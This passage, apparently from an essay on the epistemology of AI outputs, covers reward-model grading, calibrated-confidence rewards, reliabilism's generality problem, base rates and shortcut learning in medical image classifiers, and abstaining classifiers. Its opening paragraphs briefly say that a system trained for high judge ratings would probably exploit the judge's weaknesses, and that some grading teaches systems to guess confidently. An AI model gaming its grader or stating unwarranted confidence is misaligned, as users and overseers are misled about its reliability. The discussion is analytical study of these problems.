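This model rates each criticism from 0 to 9 instead of comparing pairs, so its ratings are meant to be comparable across arguments. A rating still predicts only what the experts would say. According to the post, a system trained to earn high ratings would probably also exploit the judge's weaknesses.

For some tasks, developers can replace the judge with a check. A program can run code against tests or compare a calculation with a known result, and Lean can verify a formal proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours bad answers, somebody specified the check wrongly, because a correct check would distinguish good answers from bad ones. In the tone example, a check of the final answer would give the correct, hedged reply 1 point and the wrong, confident one 0. Selection is still a danger when the check is incomplete, because code can pass every test and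 fail on a case the tests don't cover.

Even when grading is accurate, training on it can lead a system to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) criticises such grading for rewarding guesses. One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, an answer with probability p of being right earns an average of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 75 per cent, so below that the system does better to say that it doesn't know.

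*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) goes further and rewards systems for stating well-calibrated confidence along with their answers. One rule that does this uses the Brier score. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the probability of being correct that the system states. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

Because the Brier score is proper, the average reward is highest when q equals the real probability p, where it is p². A system with an 80 per cent chance of being right receives 0.64 on average if it states 80 per cent, but only 0.60 if it states 100 per cent. Since p² increases with p, the average reward is also higher when the system chooses the answer most likely to be correct. Without the first term, the system could receive the highest possible reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

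This teaches the opposite of the tone example, where an honest expression of doubt lowered the score by 1.5 points. It also gives the output content that a reward model's score lacks. A person can believe the statement "There is an 80 per cent chance that this answer is correct", and can test such statements by counting how many of the answers are right. Developers can also try to add this content to an existing reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra step that converts scores into calibrated probabilities.

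But that conversion can fail on selected answers if developers fit it to ordinary ones. In the legal example, it would have to mark the reply scoring 1.5 as wrong and the one scoring 1.0 as correct, which would reverse the ranking. Developers could fit it to do this only by using replies that somebody had checked, and for many questions, such as whether a philosophical argument is sound or personal advice is wise, no independent check exists.

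## Whether overall accuracy justifies belief in a single output

Even when people can check a program's outputs against the truth, the check gives an average over many cases, and Rosa needs to know about one particular mole. She can use an app's accuracy figure to judge its output about that mole only if her photograph is similar enough to the ones used to calculate the figure. Her photograph usually belongs to several groups of photographs at once, and the app is more accurate on some of these groups than on others.

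### One output and many accuracy figures

Reliabilists met this difficulty long before anyone applied their theory to classifiers. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her belief is plainly justified, and a reliabilist will say this is because a reliable process produced it. But the events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of process can have a success rate. These events belong to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She recognised a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is more reliable. She also identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window, and people who try to do that usually fail. Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory doesn't determine whether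 Smith's belief, or anyone else's, is justified.

Conee and Feldman think an acceptable answer must follow a general rule, because a philosopher who chooses the type case by case can always get the expected verdict. The rule must also give plausible verdicts, and it can't rely on types such as "belief based on adequate evidence", which would abandon reliabilism for a rival theory. Everyday types are too broad. A hasty glance can justify someone in believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. Scientific types are too numerous, since the same events make up an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual one. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

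The same problem arises for a classifier. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on chest X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. They then tested it there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network "flags" a finding, such as fluid around a lung, when its score passes a threshold. How often its flags were right depends on which flags one counts:

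| Flags counted | Proportion right |
|---|---|
| All flags at the NIH hospital | 36% |
| All flags at Stanford | 53% |
| All flags in Hanoi | 43% |
| The half of the Hanoi flags furthest above the threshold | 58% |

Some of the difference between hospitals comes from how the labels were produced. Software extracted them from written reports at the NIH hospital, while panels of radiologists supplied them elsewhere. Still, a Hanoi patient with a high-scoring flag could cite either 43 or 58 per cent, and someone who pooled all the flags would cite 37 per cent.

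Narrower groups seem better, but the narrowest group contains only this patient, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. Groups become too small to give a reliable rate long before that point. Suppose positive results are right 80 per cent of the time for patients over 70 and 50 per cent of the time on blurred scans. These rates don't determine how likely a positive result is to be right for a blurred scan of a 75-year-old, and the hospital may have seen only two such scans.

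Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, accept that statistics can't solve this problem for one person, but argue that it shrinks when models make predictions about many people. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and for the same 1,000 patients one gives an average probability of 60 per cent and the other gives 30. Once the hospital has counted how many return, the result will show that at least one model was wrong about the group, and its developers can correct it and look for further disagreements. Two models that fit the evidence equally well therefore can't go on disagreeing widely about large numbers of people. That should reassure the hospital, but it gives the 75-year-old no way to choose between estimates of 80 and 50 per cent.

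### Lyons on algorithms and parameters

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons answers Conee and Feldman by using psychology to identify types of process. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. Someone who multiplies 7 by 8 by adding sevens uses a different algorithm from someone who remembers a table. A parameter is a general psychological variable that affects how an algorithm runs, such as attention or the contrast of the image on the retina. On Lyons's theory, two beliefs come from the same type of process if and only if they come from the same algorithm with the same parameter values. Smith's process is something like visual recognition of natural objects, with a certain image size, contrast and level of attention. The window makes no difference unless it distorts the image.

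This rule would be useless if recognising dogs and recognising cats automatically counted as different algorithms, because then every belief might have its own algorithm. Lyons counts two abilities as using the same algorithm if damage to the underlying mechanism couldn't remove one and leave the other. So if a bird-watcher uses one algorithm for all birds but is much better with some species than with others, her beliefs about all of them can be equally justified. Lyons defends this verdict with the example of someone who "multiplies" by adding the two numbers. This person gets 2 × 2 right, but intuitively the method doesn't justify the answer.

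Applying this theory to a trained network takes some interpretation, even though anyone with the file can read every weight. Chapagai and colleagues' network has shared layers and a separate output for each finding, so one could delete the output for fluid in the lungs and keep the rest. That suggests a separate algorithm for each finding. Within a single finding, the theory will often treat easy and hard cases alike. If a mole program is good with dark melanomas and bad with pale ones, its labels for both are equally reliable in the theory's sense, unless the images also differ in something general such as contrast. The distance between a score and the threshold could plausibly be a parameter too, since Lyons counts a person's felt certainty as one. In that case, a Hanoi patient with a high-scoring flag should use the 58 per cent figure.

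The weights alone don't explain why the figures differ between hospitals, because the same network runs in Hanoi and at the NIH hospital. Lyons says that reliability depends on both the process and the environment. He deliberately leaves open which environment counts, because reliabilists disagree about it. Some choose the place where the believer is, and others choose the conditions for which the process was designed. The choice seldom matters much for recognising trees by sight, but it can matter a great deal for a trained network, since two patients at different hospitals with indistinguishable X-rays could get the same score and still have very different chances of being ill.

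### How common the disease is

The clearest reason for such a difference is the base rate, the proportion of the people tested who have the disease. Suppose a program catches 90 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of patients without cancer. Two clinics each use it on 10,000 patients:

| | Clinic where 10% have cancer | Clinic where 1% have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
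| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Positive results that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Negative results that are right | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| All results that are right | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The program is slightly more accurate overall at the clinic where cancer is rarer, yet most of its positive results there are wrong. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.90/0.05, or 18, at both clinics, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, but the odds of 1 to 99 at the clinic where cancer is rarer become only 2 to 11.

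We have so far assumed that the "malignant" labels from Rosa's app are right 78 per cent of the time, as Moleanalyzer pro's were in a test. But 195 of the 350 lesions in that test were malignant, far more than one would expect among people photographing their own moles. The program labelled 88 per cent of the malignant lesions "malignant" and 31 per cent of the benign ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates on users' moles, and 5 per cent of those moles were malignant, only 13 per cent of its "malignant" labels would be right. Rosa should still see a doctor, because a 13 per cent chance of cancer is serious. But a reliabilist who judges her belief by how often the label is right among such users can't say that the label alone justifies her in believing that the mole *is* malignant.

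When a disease is rare, a program can also be accurate without detecting any cases. Jonathan Vandenburgh points out in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that if 2 per cent of patients have a disease, any program that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right.

Showing a probability instead of a label doesn't avoid the problem, because a score that is calibrated at one base rate is wrong at another. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, give the correction. If r is the score, a the old base rate and b the new one, then

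corrected score = (b/a) × r / [(b/a) × r + ((1 − b)/(1 − a)) × (1 − r)]

A score of 0.67 at the clinic where 10 per cent of patients have cancer becomes 0.15 at the other clinic once it is corrected for how common cancer is there. The correction works only if patients with cancer look the same at both clinics, and so do patients without it.

### Right answers from irrelevant features

A network may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. In the best-known example, several teams reported during the pandemic that they could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out which features they used. The Covid images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays,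 many cropped from scientific papers. The images without Covid came from the NIH hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections could therefore help a network give the right label.

The networks did very well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to test whether such features affected the output. The predicted odds of Covid rose when they pasted in a marker of the kind more common in the Covid collection, and also when they moved the shoulders to the top of the picture.

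An external test doesn't always expose a shortcut. The Spanish collections had a similar difference in how patients were positioned, so some of the performance that remained in the external test may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from genuine signs of Covid. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that one open collection of Covid X-rays had shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals did not.

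Newer networks still learn shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Kina and Petersen trained networks on images in which three-quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and a quarter of the other patients did. On test images that followed this pattern, a standard network gave a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a patient without one 99.5 per cent of the time. On images that broke the pattern, it did so only 23 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. A patient who has a collapsed lung but no drain may not have a diagnosis yet, so a correct flag would have been most useful for the patients on whom the network did worst.

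The network had also learned something about the disease itself. Kina and Petersen adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as though collapsed lungs were equally common in both groups. The 23 per cent rose to 73, but the 99.5 per cent fell to the same figure. Large pretrained image models did better than the standard network, but they also relied on drains.

Programs that classify moles can have the same fault. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' ink marks on the skin among the known shortcuts and says networks can also use cues people don't notice. If surgeons mostly mark moles they already suspect, a program that relies on ink could be accurate in their clinic but useless to Rosa at home.

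### The same network at a new hospital

A network can classify X-rays badly at a new hospital even if it still ranks patients well. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' network flagged 1 of the 121 X-rays that showed fluid in the lungs, compared with 42 per cent of such X-rays at the NIH hospital. It still gave an X-ray with fluid a higher score than one without it more than 82 per cent of the time, but the threshold for flagging an X-ray was wrong for Stanford's images. For some other findings, the network detected a larger proportion of cases at Stanford, so a doctor could not correct for the move just by trusting every flag a little less.

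Calibration can worsen just as unevenly. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), one network's average calibration error for fluid around the lungs rose from 0.100 to 0.181 on a new collection of images, and the effect of changing collections varied between diseases. In most settings, calibration was worse for patients with no additional diseases, whose cases were less like the training data, than for those with several.

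These results are a problem for any account of reliability that doesn't specify the cases in which a program is reliable. Durán favours defining a reliable instrument as one that would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not those cases have occurred. This definition is sensible, but whether a program meets it depends heavily on which range counts as appropriate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software had a good record on Ariane 4 flights, but on Ariane 5 a velocity was too large for its number format, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

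Paul Humphreys uses rare disasters of this kind to argue that a high success rate is not enough for reliability. He thinks people should stop calling a face-recognition program reliable if it identifies the wrong person as a criminal, even if it is nearly always right. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. With Ariane 5, nobody had properly verified that the old code suited the new rocket. Durán's reply explains the rocket's failure well, but it is less convincing for a well-tested face-recognition program that makes one mistake in 100,000 under normal conditions. That mistake could be terrible for the person accused, but any theory that allows justified beliefs to be false has to accept that such mistakes can happen.

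### Justified belief without knowledge

Vandenburgh accepts that a doctor may be justified in believing a program's outputs if the program is accurate for patients like the one the doctor is seeing. But Vandenburgh argues that this isn't enough to make the program trustworthy, because people should be able to *know* that the outputs are correct, and knowledge requires getting the right answer for the right reason.

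Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't know the time, because they are right by luck. In another standard example, a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses. The belief that a Blue Bus vehicle was responsible has an 80 per cent chance of being true, but that isn't enough for anyone to know it is true, or for a court to hold the company liable. Vandenburgh thinks some classifiers offer only this kind of statistical evidence.

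Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to separate the good cases from the bad. A belief is safe if it couldn't easily have been false, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. The belief about the clock isn't safe, since the clock would also have shown 8:14 a minute later. A belief based on a positive result from a Covid detector that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders isn't safe either, since a healthy patient who stood slightly differently could easily have got the same result.

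A program can use an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Vandenburgh describes one that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant input, y, which is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The result is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, so the program uses y but never makes a mistake. Evidence that a network uses the background of an image is therefore a reason to test it, but doesn't prove that its outputs are unsafe.

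Safety also depends on where people use the program. A detector might distinguish Covid patients from healthy people but mistake SARS for Covid. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct positive results are unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh compares this with Goldman's story about a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Most philosophers think the driver doesn't know that it is a barn but is still justified in believing so. Lyons can explain this because the driver uses the same visual process to recognise tractors and train stations, so a few fake barns hardly affect its overall reliability. But a Covid detector only detects Covid, so if enough SARS patients arrive, most of its positive results will be wrong, and on a reliabilist view the doctor may lose justification as well as knowledge.

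It is hard to say which situations are similar enough to count. Vandenburgh suggests including any possibility whose probability, given the output, is above some threshold. But suppose ten rare diseases each account for 2 per cent of a program's positive results, all of them wrong. With a threshold of 5 per cent, each disease is too unlikely to count, although a fifth of the positive results are wrong. The diseases do count if they are grouped together as "some other disease". This is much like the generality problem, except that the difficulty is how to group possibilities rather than processes.

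### Where Grindrod and Vandenburgh disagree

Grindrod argues that beliefs based on a learning algorithm can be safe. In the Google Maps example, the algorithm would have worked the same way in any similar situation. For the app to be wrong, many phones on the King's Road would have had to move as if they were in a jam when there wasn't one, which could not easily have happened.

Vandenburgh could accept this conclusion about traffic. Grindrod and Vandenburgh disagree about how much it helps to hold the algorithm fixed. Grindrod uses the fixed algorithm to argue that errors are remote, while Vandenburgh asks whether the world could have been different in a way that the fixed algorithm would miss. A stopped clock also works the same way in every similar situation, so it would show the same time even if the actual time were different. Google Maps does better because slow-moving phones are closely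 connected with slow-moving cars, whereas a patient's position on an X-ray has no such connection with Covid.

Grindrod claims only that nothing about learning algorithms prevents beliefs based on them from being safe, and doubts whether beliefs based on cancer-detection programs meet a related condition, sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. Developers often accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, so a patient who tests positive might well have tested positive even without cancer.

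Vandenburgh's argument shows that an accurate program's output may not give knowledge, but it doesn't show that people should ignore outputs that fall short of knowledge. A doctor at the clinic where 67 per cent of positive results are right doesn't know from a positive result that a patient has cancer. But if she knows the base rate and the program's error rates, she may know that cancer is *likely*, which is reason enough to order a biopsy.

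### Classifiers that abstain

Another approach is to ask the program for more than a label. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, treat a network's label as a belief and look for its justification among similar training cases. Overall accuracy, they argue, can't justify an individual prediction. Their "epistemic classifier" works as follows:

1. The network labels a new case.
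2. The system finds the training cases within a set distance of it. It measures distance between the network's internal activity for the two cases, usually at more than one layer.
3. It collects the labels of these neighbours.
4. If the neighbours all have the network's label, the verdict is "I know". If some have that label and others don't, it is "I may know". If the system finds no neighbours at one of the layers, or none with the network's label, it is "I don't know".

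The distance has to be chosen carefully. If it is tiny, no case has neighbours, so the system never classifies any case as known. If it is huge, every case has neighbours of all kinds, so the verdict is always "I may know".

In a test on German traffic signs, the original network labelled 97.4 per cent of the signs correctly. The verdict was "I know" for 49 per cent of the signs, and 99.9 per cent of those labels were right. But 95 per cent of the remaining labels were also right, so a user who discarded them would have lost many correct labels. A simpler system that gave the verdict "I know" whenever the network's confidence was high did about as well.

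The advantage of using neighbours appeared when Virani and colleagues altered the images to fool the network. On altered handwritten digits, the simpler system marked 85 per cent of its answers as known, but fewer than 3 per cent of those were correct. The epistemic classifier marked almost none as known. On altered traffic signs, it marked 14 per cent as known, nearly all of them wrongly, compared with 63 per cent for the simpler system.

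Virani and colleagues drop truth from their definition of knowledge, so "I know" means that the training data support the label. A reliabilist can still use that verdict, because labels marked "I know" form a narrower group with its own success rate. An evidentialist may value the neighbouring training examples because they are evidence about this particular case. If an AI system could consult them before relying on its built-in classifier, it would have something closer to a reason for its belief than a score alone.

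However, neighbours can support a wrong answer if the training data are flawed. If a healthy patient's X-ray has a type of marker common in the Covid collection, a network that relies on markers may treat it as similar to Covid X-rays. The neighbours will then all have the label "Covid", and the system will report "I know". Mislabelled neighbours would also support the wrong answer. Virani and colleagues admit that their distance measure often fails to match real similarity, especially near the network's input, and that searching for neighbours is impractical in very large networks.

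Later work has not found a signal that reliably identifies wrong outputs. According to Chapagai and colleagues, no measure of confidence consistently beats simple ones across medical tasks and changes of hospital. They tested whether heatmaps of the image regions behind a flag could help, by measuring how much of the heat fell on the chest. Adding this measurement to an error detector never raised its score by more than 0.011, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The distance from the threshold was usually the best single signal, but it scored only 0.61 to 0.69.

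If a clinic in Hanoi kept only the half of its flags that scored furthest above the threshold, it would be abstaining on the other half. Of the flags it kept, 42 per cent would be false, so a radiologist would still need to check them.
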